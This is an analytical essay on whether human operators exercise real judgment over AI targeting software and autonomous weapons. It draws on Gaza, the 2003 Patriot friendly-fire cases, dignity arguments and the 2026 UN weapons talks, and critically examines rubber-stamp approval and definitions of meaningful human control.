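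A more hopeful reply is that software could give people more time and information. If it assembles a file in a minute instead of an hour, the analyst can spend 59 more minutes deciding. Amy Neustein defends Lavender on partly similar grounds in an opinion piece summarised by the Lebanese outlet Lebanon24. She argues that Israel had to work quickly because of the hostages and foreign pressure to end the war, and that relying only on manual checks might have pushed the army towards less precise methods. She adds that human analysts also make mistakes and have biases.

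All of this could be true, and it would help to justify using the software even if doing so wronged the officers. But the extra time helps their judgment only if they get it. The officer who called himself a stamp of approval said that working this way saved a lot of time, and his army seems to have used much of that time to attack more targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that the evidence points more to speed than to accuracy.

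That suggests the fault lies in policy, since software does not set quotas or decide how many civilians an army may kill. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the Israeli cabinet that the army had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, according to a later +972 investigation relayed by TRT Haber, a Turkish state broadcaster openly hostile to Israel. Abraham's sources also described commanders who demanded a continuous stream of targets, and early rules that allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant.

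The strike on the Jabalia refugee camp on 31 October 2023 is the best evidence for this reply. Israeli forces wanted to kill a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, but did not know which building he was under. According to two veterans in Haaretz, officers therefore chose several occupied buildings, expected about 100 people to be killed or wounded, and referred the decision to the chief of staff. One of the veterans thought about 250 had died. In this account, the people involved considered the case, knew roughly what would happen and went ahead, rather than merely carrying out a machine's decision.

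Human judgment therefore does not guarantee restraint. This is a problem for Renic and Schwarz, but not for the argument about executors, which is that an institution wrongs a person by using her to carry out a grave act without her judging it. That can be true even if people who judge would not spare lives. If commanders set a pace at which nobody could judge, they use her in this way through that policy. The software still matters, because an army that can find only 50 targets a year cannot meet a demand for thousands.

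### Which premises hold

Step 1, that people should perform grave acts on their own judgment, has surprisingly broad support. The Israeli rules require an analyst to examine every suggestion independently, and American law reserves authorisation for the government. If either country thought a machine's recommendation was enough, it would have little reason for such rules. But the rules may exist for the sake of the people under attack rather than the analyst.

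Step 2 holds if the officers' account is accurate, but not if the military's is. Analysts who examine the basis of each suggestion, as the military says they do, are exercising judgment, not just carrying out the software's decisions, even if they usually agree with it. Nobody outside the armed forces can say whether Maven's analysts do this, and practice probably differs between units.

Step 3 requires that the army used its officers as executors, and whether it did depends partly on why they were there. An army could say it wanted them to catch obvious mistakes, such as a woman on the list, and that would be a real function, if a small one. Their instructions would help show whether anybody wanted more from them than that.

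No record can settle step 4, but the facts in Gaza matter to the strongest argument for it. That argument depends on the institution claiming that people exercise judgment when it does not allow them to. The Israeli military says publicly that analysts thoroughly explore each suggestion. If the officer's 20 seconds were typical and his superiors knew it, the military was presenting machine decisions as his. The military may also be unable to reply that he volunteered, since Israel conscripts soldiers and calls up reservists. If the military's description is accurate, this complaint does not apply.

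A fairly ordinary set of records would settle most of the factual dispute:

- how long each reviewer had a case open, and which pieces of evidence she looked at
- her own view of the target, entered before she saw the score
- how often reviewers refused, and what happened to them afterwards
- who changed the threshold, when, and what error rate they expected
- what an investigation later found out about the people who died

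The armies probably have some of this already. Human Rights Watch sent the Israeli military detailed questions in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published its findings that September. The last item may hardly exist. According to a +972 investigation relayed by TRT Haber, the army recorded as a terrorist everyone it killed after the software had marked them, and by August 2026 it had examined only about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks.

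Investigators could estimate the error rate from a random sample instead of examining every strike. If about one identification in ten was wrong, a sample of 400 would give the rate to within about three percentage points, provided that investigators could still find out who each person was. In a destroyed neighbourhood, identifying one person might take weeks.

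## Weapons that select their own targets

American Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, killing three airmen. British and American inquiries followed, and investigators know much more about how these men died than about most of the strikes in Gaza. The Patriot, a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and other missiles, can find, classify and attack a target with very little human help, so its crew may only have to supervise it.

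Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, explains the system's two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Switching to automatic mode therefore changes the crew's role from approving attacks to supervising them.

### The Tornado and the F/A-18

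Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The crew had about a minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the system classifying the aircraft and the missile destroying it. Both figures could be right, since the longer period includes the missile's flight.

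The crew had a minute, twice as long as the analyst has for each house, but they could find out little in that time. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the signal, had a fault that the men on board did not know about. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked a full picture of the airspace.

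They would have done best to wait, because the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. They also believed that the missile was heading toward them, which made it hard to wait.

After this, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. They had the batteries keep their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, and had either forgotten or never known that they were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the missile homed in on a US Navy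 F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

US Central Command gave a different explanation, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. It said that the battery had mistaken the aircraft itself for an Iraqi missile, and that the air defence headquarters had then wrongly designated the aircraft's path as a missile track. In both accounts, the people in charge acted on an incorrect track.

The crew that shot down the Tornado launched the missile because they accepted the machine's classification, which makes them executors in much the same sense as the analyst. The other crew's tactical director set off a machine decision by accident. He did not know that he was authorising anything, and nobody meant to launch at that moment. He could have aborted the missile, but he first had to understand what had just happened.

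### What the inquiries concluded

The British board found eight contributory factors, including the faulty transponder, the crew's training and the rules of engagement. It also criticised the Patriot computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles, which were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, although the crew faced only Iraq's. Central Command's investigation blamed the transponder for the misidentification. It found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, and nobody faced discipline, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

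The tactical director in the F/A-18 case fared worse, because an army board recommended that he be reprimanded for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thinks the board judged him in hindsight, since both crews had done what the army trained them to do. The recommendation also fits Elish's account of moral crumple zones, because the director was the person nearest to the accident.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, looked at the whole system and found that the Patriot's operation was "largely automatic", which would suit heavy missile attacks but did not suit this war. Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

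These figures help explain how trusting the system could be both reasonable and dangerous. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, a low rate of about one in 20,500. But they engaged only eleven targets, so those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the total, a share the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. A crew could be right that the Patriot hardly ever mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile, and still be wrong to conclude that a missile on the screen was almost certainly real.

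Crews also need skill to question what the screen shows, and they had been losing that skill. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". These are skills of attention, not moral skills, but their decline shows that people can lose the ability to check a machine while still officially in charge of it.

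Hawley goes further, saying that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the rules. American policy had long required "positive human control" over such systems, but in his experience officials said they had met this requirement when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console. He doubts that even good training would solve the problem, because people are very bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then intervening correctly within a minute.

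This is good evidence for step 2 of the argument, that some arrangements leave a person to act without judging, but weaker evidence for step 4, that such an arrangement is contrary to the person's dignity when the act is grave. The crew who fired at the Tornado thought they were destroying a missile and would harm nobody, so they did not knowingly carry out a decision to kill.

The deaths also do not prove that people would have done better without the automation. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The Defense Science Board also describes a third incident, in which the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. The board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, but did not suggest returning to aiming by hand.

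### Leaving a weapon to find its target

A Patriot crew is present when the system fires, but other weapons can attack hours after their operator has launched them. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, describe the Israeli Harpy as probably the best existing example. It is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles an area until it finds a target, and it searches for enemy radar signals. Whoever launches it knows what kind of object it will attack and roughly where, but may not know which radar it will hit.

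Many people believe that an autonomous weapon first hunted human beings in Libya in 2020, because of a short passage in a report that a United Nations panel of experts sent to the Security Council in March 2021. The panel said that as forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated, drones "or" lethal autonomous weapons, such as the Turkish-made Kargu-2, hunted down and "remotely engaged" the soldiers and their convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons, once programmed, needed no data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

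The passage describes what the weapons could do without a data link but doesn't state whether anyone had switched off the link during these attacks. The word "or" makes it unclear which weapon hit whom, and "remotely engaged" could easily describe a person flying a drone by video. The panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2 acting on its own. After the story spread, the head of the company that makes the Kargu-2 said it could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. He had an obvious interest in saying so, though his company had also advertised the weapon's autonomous features. The report is therefore evidence that such a weapon was in Libya and might have worked without an operator, but not that it did.

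Later evidence from the Russia-Ukraine war is better, although most of it comes from the two sides or from manufacturers. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled drones into Russia on lorries and attacked bombers at several airfields. Each drone had a pilot. The service said some drones lost their signal and finished their missions using artificial intelligence, following planned routes to targets people had already chosen. If this is accurate, the machines took over much of the flying but did not select the targets.

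*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones at once. The drones coordinated which one would strike and when, which gave them real control over the attack, but people chose the target and so largely kept the decision to attack.

The most worrying case is a Russian attack drone called the V2U. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published an analysis of its parts, including its computer, and said that its main feature was the ability to search for and select targets by itself. But wreckage is much better evidence of what a weapon was built to do than of what its operator told it to do on a particular day. It is not publicly known how narrowly the Russian operators define the area or the kind of target.

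In each of these cases, people are known to have chosen the target or may have done so, so none clearly shows a machine choosing to kill a particular person whom nobody had picked out. Such a killing could have happened without leaving any public evidence, because an attack looks much the same from the ground whether or not somebody approved it.

### Whether each step takes more away

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns comes close to saying that a person loses more with each step along the human-control spectrum. He describes a process of "increasing depersonalisation". Remote control lets the operator be physically absent from the place where the weapon strikes. Autonomy also makes her "psychologically" absent, because she no longer decides on the spot to open fire.

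The rival view is that the executor's loss is greatest in the middle, where a machine decides and a person acts. Neither Heyns nor Leveringhaus argues for this, but it follows fairly directly from the fact that an executor is someone who carries out a machine's decisions. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon chooses where and when to do so, and the machine then carries out its own decisions, whereas the analyst has to carry out the machine's decisions herself.

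To compare the two views, suppose four people each take part in 100 attacks. The drone pilot studies every target. The approver has time to study five, and approves the other 95 because the machine proposed them. The supervisor has time to study two, and lets the other 98 attacks go ahead. The last person launches weapons that find all 100 targets on their own.

| Position | Targets the person judged | Unjudged attacks she approved | Unjudged attacks she allowed or set off |
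|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Approval | 5 | 95 | 0 |
| Supervision | 2 | 0 | 98 |
| Activation only | 0 | 0 | 100 |

People judge fewer individual targets at each step, as Heyns would expect, but the number of machine decisions they approve one by one rises from 0 to 95 and then returns to 0. The bottom row is the worst if the complaint is that people have less power over who dies, but the step where people approve machine decisions is the worst if the complaint is that an institution makes them put their names to judgments they have not made.

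In the flight simulator experiment by Berberian and colleagues, people felt less that they had caused a manoeuvre with each stage that the computer took over, which gives the steady view some support. But a person with nothing to do is right to feel less like the author of what happens, and the approver's problem is that she has to act as its author anyway.

Supervision is the hardest role to classify. The supervisor does not approve attacks, but if she could have stopped one and did not, we may reasonably hold her partly responsible for it. Leveringhaus grants that an operator's chance of overriding such a weapon may be "vanishingly small". If so, she is only a witness, though her employer may still describe her as the human in control.

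The bottom row also covers a very wide range of cases. Suppose an officer sends a weapon to attack military vehicles on a stretch of desert road, where she has counted four and seen nothing else for hours. The weapon will arrive in five minutes. It may select which of the four to hit, but she has judged all of them to be targets, so her decision covers whichever one it hits. Now suppose she sends the same weapon to patrol for a day in a town with forty vehicles, four of them military. By evening, any of the forty might be carrying children. She still chose where and when to use the weapon, but she decided very little about what it would destroy.

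Heyns allows for the desert case, in which someone deploys an autonomous weapon where there are no civilians. He says that person has already decided, from what he calls the "wider loop", whom to spare and how much harm to accept. He would also accept a weapon that enters a building to kill a particular commander soon after somebody has identified him. Heyns judges such cases by how close the human decision is to the attack in space and time, which the bottom row alone does not establish.

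How long a weapon operates matters because the person who activated it might change her mind. Leveringhaus compares autonomous weapons to landmines, which go on killing after a war ends, and asks how anyone could regain control of an autonomous submarine somewhere on the high seas. An officer who cannot recall the submarine after a ceasefire has lost power over her own earlier decision. Someone who approves each target does not have this problem, because she can at least reject the next one.

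The person who activates a weapon can also be an executor. If targeting software tells an officer to launch a weapon over a certain grid square at noon, and she does so without forming a view of her own, a machine has decided even where and when to launch it. Armies that use software to plan attacks and autonomous weapons to carry them out could easily create such a job.

The loss of agency therefore does not grow steadily with a weapon's autonomy. A person usually has less power over each death as weapons become more autonomous, but how far she is just carrying out a machine's decisions depends on how her work is arranged, and this can be worst when she has to approve every attack. A careful officer on the desert road keeps more of her agency than the analyst does, even though the officer's weapon is more autonomous.

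### Death by algorithm

Most writers on dignity and autonomous weapons begin with the person the weapon kills, who has a much stronger complaint than the officer who sends it over the town for a day. The officer may have no complaint about how the army has treated her.

Heyns asks whether weapons that select their own targets can do so as lawfully as people do, and whether they should have the power to kill even if they can. He thinks many debates stop after the first question. He calls the new possibility of being killed by a machine's decision "death by algorithm".

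His answer draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued in 2012 that the law of war presupposes human judgment. As Sharkey explains, Asaro's point was partly that legal rules need a kind of interpretation that the rules of chess don't. Under Red Cross guidelines, for example, a civilian becomes a lawful target only if what he does is harmful enough, causes the harm directly and is meant to help one side against the other. Somebody has to interpret that rule to decide whether a man who drives food to fighters meets it.

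Asaro also had an argument that would apply to a machine that interpreted the rules perfectly. In Heyns's version, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has the authority to use lethal force without applying their mind to whether they should.
2. People cannot delegate an authority that they do not have.
3. So nobody can authorise a machine to kill when no person has applied their mind to it.

The argument is valid, but whether it succeeds depends on how specific the thinking in premise 1 must be. If someone has to think about each individual, the premise forbids much of ordinary warfare, in which soldiers may lawfully attack enemy soldiers as a group. Heyns accepts that they may, and requires human deliberation somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, though not for "every individual release of force". This weaker requirement makes the premise much more plausible, but the officer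 on the desert road can meet it.

Heyns supports his view by comparing autonomous weapons to mandatory death sentences, to which courts and human rights bodies have objected. Under such a sentence, a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die, and the judge cannot consider the particular prisoner. An autonomous weapon similarly applies a general decision to people whom nobody has considered individually. The comparison works well for the town but less well for a battle, where there is no time for anything like a trial.

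Heyns's other comparison works less well. In 2006, Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because this would violate the passengers' dignity. Heyns objects that the legislature had decided in advance that a certain group of people could be killed. But the minister would still have had to decide about the particular aircraft. The ruling supports the idea that dignity can outweigh saving lives, but it also suggests that a human decision is not enough to protect dignity.

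Heyns argues that a person killed by an autonomous weapon is treated as an object to destroy, with no chance of appealing to the enemy's humanity. He cites Franz Stigler, a German fighter pilot who came upon a badly damaged American bomber in December 1943. Stigler could have earned a medal by shooting it down, but he escorted it to safety instead. Heyns says that before a soldier kills, the attack must be lawful and a human being must also think it necessary, and an autonomous weapon removes the second requirement.

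Heyns admits that most people under attack have no real chance of mercy, but he thinks the faint hope of it matters to everybody who might one day be a target. His argument depends on what the operator can see. Stigler flew close enough to see the bomber's condition. The analyst has only thirty seconds to look at a photograph, so the man in the house has hardly more hope of mercy from her than from a machine. Human feeling can also make things worse. Heyns notes that soldiers sometimes commit atrocities out of fear or revenge, and that a robot could wait to be shot at before firing.

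### Dignity as the ground for a ban

Rosert and Sauer want campaigners against autonomous weapons to put dignity first. Campaigners have mostly argued that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians, an approach that worked well against landmines and cluster bombs. Rosert and Sauer think this argument is true for now but could become obsolete, since better software might one day make the distinction. They also dislike the implication that using such weapons against soldiers would be fine as long as no civilians got hurt, because soldiers have dignity too and a machine that kills them reduces them to data points.

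They consider the objection that a dead person is equally dead whoever did the killing. Following Asaro, they reply that a death is "meaningless and arbitrary" if nobody meant it. They think the difference matters even more to the society that does the killing, because citizens may stop caring about what their country does if no soldier has to live with what happened. That could well be true, but it is a prediction about the citizens and does not show that anyone wronged the person who died.

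Critics complain that dignity is vague. Defenders of the dignity argument answer that "civilian" and "proportionate" are vague too, and the law of war still uses both. The comparison is only partly fair, because lawyers have applied those terms to many cases and largely agree about the clear ones, whereas people who agree that dignity matters still disagree about whether ordinary artillery violates it.

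Rosert and Sauer also cite surveys in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed such weapons and 71 per cent of Germans opposed letting artificial intelligence control weapons in war. They think most people react instinctively, so appeals to dignity should persuade them. Leveringhaus warns that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics, because people may recoil from harmless things and accept terrible ones.

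Sharkey also supports a ban, but she reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Rosert and Sauer about how to argue for it. She agrees that the word "dignity" would help a campaign, but finds it more convincing to point out what machines cannot do, such as recognise that armed children are acting under duress. Rosert and Sauer's argument is more durable, since no improvement in software could refute it. But it still needs good reasons to support it, and Sharkey's evidence about today's machines is much easier to check.

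### Whether a bomb shows more respect

Campaigners often say that machines violate dignity because they cannot understand the value of the lives they take. Bombs and bullets cannot understand it either, so this objection alone would apply to every weapon ever made.

Sharkey sets out three ways to respond. People could say that all war is against human dignity, or that any weapon is if it causes extreme suffering, as chemical weapons do. Or they could insist that a machine's decision to kill violates dignity in a distinct way. She finds it unclear which answer is right, but concludes that autonomous weapons are not unique in compromising dignity. She reports Birnbacher's view that the real threat to civilians' dignity is the intense dread of living under such weapons, a dread that people living under remotely piloted drones may also feel.

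Leveringhaus distinguishes the decision to kill enemy soldiers from the selection of which ones to kill. The person who programs a weapon to attack enemy soldiers makes the decision, and the machine only selects among them. In war, that selection has always been left to chance. When an artillery crew fires a shell at enemy positions, it kills whoever happens to be nearby. If the shell does not violate those soldiers' dignity, Leveringhaus sees no reason why the machine would.

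One could reply that the gunner at least understands what death is and risks his own life. Leveringhaus answers with NATO's 1999 bombing campaign over Kosovo, in which pilots flew at 15,000 feet, received coordinates and released their bombs without ever seeing the people below. He thinks either all such killing threatens dignity, which would support pacifism, or none of it does.

One can object to some deaths caused by weapons that select their own targets without objecting to deaths caused by artillery. An artillery crew's commander can consider whether a position should come under fire now, who is likely to be there and what the attack would achieve. The soldier who dies is unlucky, but somebody has considered the attack that killed him. A weapon that spends a day looking for people over a town might kill someone in a place and at a time that nobody considered.

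This reply creates a problem for Heyns and for Rosert and Sauer, because it no longer separates machines from other weapons. A carelessly planned barrage would fail the same test, and so would the analyst's strike, while the attack on the desert road would pass. The best version of the dignity argument is therefore about killing that nobody has properly considered. Autonomous weapons make such killing much easier, but Sharkey is right that they are not unique.

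Leveringhaus's argument about soldiers who can refuse to fire is an objection to these weapons that does not rely on dignity. He does not think enemy soldiers have a right to mercy, so he would accept the loss of mercy if the weapons saved enough lives. Heyns would not, just as he would not permit torture to save lives. Leveringhaus's position is more modest and easier to defend, but under it the man in the house could not claim that he himself was wronged.

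### Where the two arguments part

The argument about the person who acts and the argument about the person who dies are both objections to a missing judgment. The first concerns whether the person who acts judged the case beforehand, and the second concerns whether anybody did.

| Arrangement | Person who acts | Person killed |
|---|---|---|
| A drone pilot studies a target and attacks it | Uses her own judgment | Somebody considered the attack |
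| The analyst approves a house in thirty seconds | Executor | Nobody considered the attack |
| The analyst approves a house that her commander has secretly studied for a week | Executor | Somebody considered the attack |
| An officer sends a weapon against four vehicles on an empty road | Uses her own judgment | Somebody considered the attack |
| An officer sends a weapon over a town for a day | Not an executor if she chose this herself | Nobody considered the attack |

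In the third row, the army has told the analyst that the decision is hers when it is not, so she may have a complaint even though her commander took the target's life seriously. In the last row, the officer made a real choice and may deserve blame for its recklessness, but nobody used her to carry out a decision she had not made. The person killed has the stronger complaint in that case. In the second row, both the target and the person carrying out the decision may have been wronged.

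Heyns thinks autonomous weapons also threaten the dignity of the people in whose name they kill, because dignity includes making moral choices and being responsible for the results. Those people would include the officer who launches an autonomous weapon and her fellow citizens. But the officer makes a moral choice when she launches it, and citizens can make one when they vote for a government that buys it. Heyns's worry has more force where an army uses the weapons secretly, or where nobody can find out afterwards what they did. He also accepts that under meaningful human control autonomous weapons could increase people's control over the results of their actions, and so arguably enhance their dignity.

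A remedy for one complaint may do nothing for the other. If the army removed the analyst and let the software launch the strikes, she would no longer have to carry out the software's decisions, but the man in the house would still die without anyone having considered whether he should. If the army then answered the objection on his behalf by hiring someone new to approve each strike in thirty seconds, he would hardly be better off, and a person would again be carrying out the software's decisions.

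## Rules and designs meant to keep the decision with people

Any rule or design meant to keep people in charge should therefore be judged by whether the analyst's answer comes to depend on what she has found out and thought about the house. If she could comply fully without thinking about the house, she is only giving a signature rather than making a judgment.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners against autonomous weapons have demanded "meaningful human control" since about 2013, often without agreeing on what it means. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven carefully defined it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Their definition has two conditions and adapts John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a mechanism that is their own and responds to reasons.

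- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** One can trace what the system does to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and knows that others may hold them responsible for it.

The "system" includes people as well as equipment. In the analyst's case it consists of the software, the aircraft, the analyst and her commanders.

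We can test for tracking by changing a fact that matters and seeing whether the outcome changes. If the man in the house is a schoolteacher and not a fighter, the army has a decisive reason to spare him. The arrangement fails the tracking condition because neither the software nor the analyst can detect the difference, so the strike goes ahead.

Suppose engineers give the software a list of school employees, and it stops proposing their houses as targets. The system now tracks at least this reason. Suppose also that the commander has studied the software's mistakes and accepts that he must answer for them, which satisfies tracing. The analyst still glances at a photograph and clicks. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control, by this definition, while the person who approves its targets remains an executor.

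The definition was meant to keep machines responsive to human reasons, through whichever people are best placed to do it, so this is not a mistake in it. For the definition to protect the analyst as well, she would have to meet both conditions herself. Her approval would have to vary with the facts about the house, and she would have to understand the software well enough to answer for relying on it.

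It also matters whose reasons the system tracks. Software that produces as many targets as a commander demands tracks his reasons closely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system to track *moral* reasons, which rules out a mere desire for more targets. But someone still has to decide how many civilian deaths are acceptable to kill a junior militant, and armies and their critics disagree about that.

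### What the UN experts agreed

From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts drafted elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. The report requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict.

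Delegates argued at length about the order of those words. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the July draft had "human judgement and control" and the 2025 version had "context-appropriate human judgment and control". In the debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel objected that the July wording suggested ongoing human control over a weapon in operation, when people might instead exercise judgment through the weapon's design, its operating limits or the decision to activate it. The United Kingdom also preferred the new order, because human mechanisms are only some of the controls that armed forces use. Bangladesh's delegate feared that human involvement would become "merely remote or procedural", much like the worry about signatures.

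Ireland had proposed that people keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore pointed out that an air defence system may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which is too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The Patriot crews' experience confirms this for air defence, but the point doesn't apply to a target such as a house, which will still be there the next day and so leaves time for a person to intervene.

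The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon. If that is right, an officer who plans an attack carefully can satisfy the law on behalf of everyone below her, whatever the operator is thinking. The agreed requirement protects the lawfulness of the attack, and the operator's agency only where lawfulness depends on it.

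Some of what the group discussed might have done more for operators. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the measures in the July draft:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess legal obligations and ethical considerations
- limits on the type of target, the time, the area, the scale and the number of engagements
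- assurance that only a person can change the weapon's targets and mission parameters
- the ability to deactivate the weapon

The adopted report still specifies measures of control, but Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says it omits ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. For the analyst, the loss of explainability is probably the most serious, because she cannot endorse or reject reasons that nobody can give her.

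When the chair presented his revised draft on 3 September, he also explained a smaller change. Because understanding is difficult to ensure, he said, the text would instead ensure that a system "can be understood" (United Nations transcript). An army could comply with this by keeping a good manual, even if no operator had read it. Stop Killer Robots had reminded delegates at the group's March session that the point was to stop the quality and substance of human decisions from eroding, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF.

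States also disagree about how much the text requires. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations. The ICRC insisted that all of them apply to every autonomous weapon, though the details may vary. Türkiye stated for the record that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard.

### Why the analyst's software falls outside

None of this wording would apply to the analyst. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Her software identifies and selects targets, but no attack happens until she clicks. Lavender and Maven, as their users describe them, fall outside the definition for the same reason.

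In a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair said that the final characterisation depends on what a system is capable of, not its intended purpose. A weapon with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count even when its crew approves each shot.

He also distinguished between a category of targets, within which the weapon itself selects what to attack, and a specific group that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. The characterisation covers the category but apparently not the specific group. The distinction is sensible, and is roughly the difference between an officer who sends a weapon over a town and one who has counted four vehicles on a desert road.

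But suppose that targeting software proposes the formation and an officer approves it in thirty seconds. If her approval counts as determining the group herself, a signature is enough to take the weapon outside the rules. It should count only if she formed her own view, and the characterisation would be much better if it said so.

### The ICRC's additions

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) welcomed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but proposed two additions. One would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or approach, or whose target profiles represent people. The other would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

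The ICRC argues for the prohibition mainly on behalf of those under attack. It thinks such weapons would pose a significant risk to civilians, or to wounded or surrendering soldiers, in almost any realistic battle. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

The argument for restricting targets to objectives that are military by nature uses the example of a civilian bus. The bus may be a lawful target in the morning, when it carries troops, but not in the afternoon, when it carries civilians again. A tank's status does not change in this way. The restriction would help the people on the bus. It would also help the person who activates the weapon, because she can judge in advance that any tank in the area is a target, but not what a bus will be carrying.

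The prohibition could have the perverse effect of putting more people in the analyst's position. An army that may not let a weapon select people by itself can still have software select them and a person approve each one, and the prohibition would not cover that software. The people under attack might still be safer if some of those approving the targets judged carefully.

### The American directive

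The United States set out its policy in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have said that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that no single level suits every weapon.

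The directive covers more of the analyst's situation than the UN text does, because it includes semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets an operator has selected. Software in such a weapon may find possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them and rank them. The directive also requires adequate training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand. These requirements could protect an operator's judgment, though the stated aims are mostly to prevent unintended attacks and comply with the law.

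The directive has the same weakness as the UN characterisation. New autonomous weapons generally need a special review by senior officials, but semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. The department therefore benefits legally from having an operator select the targets, whether or not she thinks about the selection. A separate intelligence platform that sends a list of targets to a weapon's crew probably isn't a weapon system, so the directive would regulate the weapon but not the list.

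### The November conference

Supporters of a treaty hoped that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, would turn the experts' report into negotiations. The conference agreed on two more years of work to "elaborate" an instrument, and a group of governmental experts will also recommend its legal nature, Anews reports. A binding protocol remains possible. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

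About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. All 128 parties have to agree, and 70 of them already supported negotiations in September. Before the conference, seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) unsuccessfully proposed a negotiating mandate.

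Their case is largely about timing. In the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), Brazil's ambassador said that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate, before armies came to depend on the weapons. Austria had warned at the September meeting that differing national interpretations could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion would not settle what the last one had left open. Pope Leo XIV, whose *Magnifica Humanitas* condemns the reduction of people to data, also urged quick action.

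Russia told the September meeting that existing law already applies in full to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It said that such weapons could reduce harm, and that human control was important but each state should choose its form. Türkiye did not want the experts' work to become a step towards a binding instrument. Russia is right that the law of war still applies. But if each state may choose the form of human control, a state could choose one that gives a person only thirty seconds to decide.

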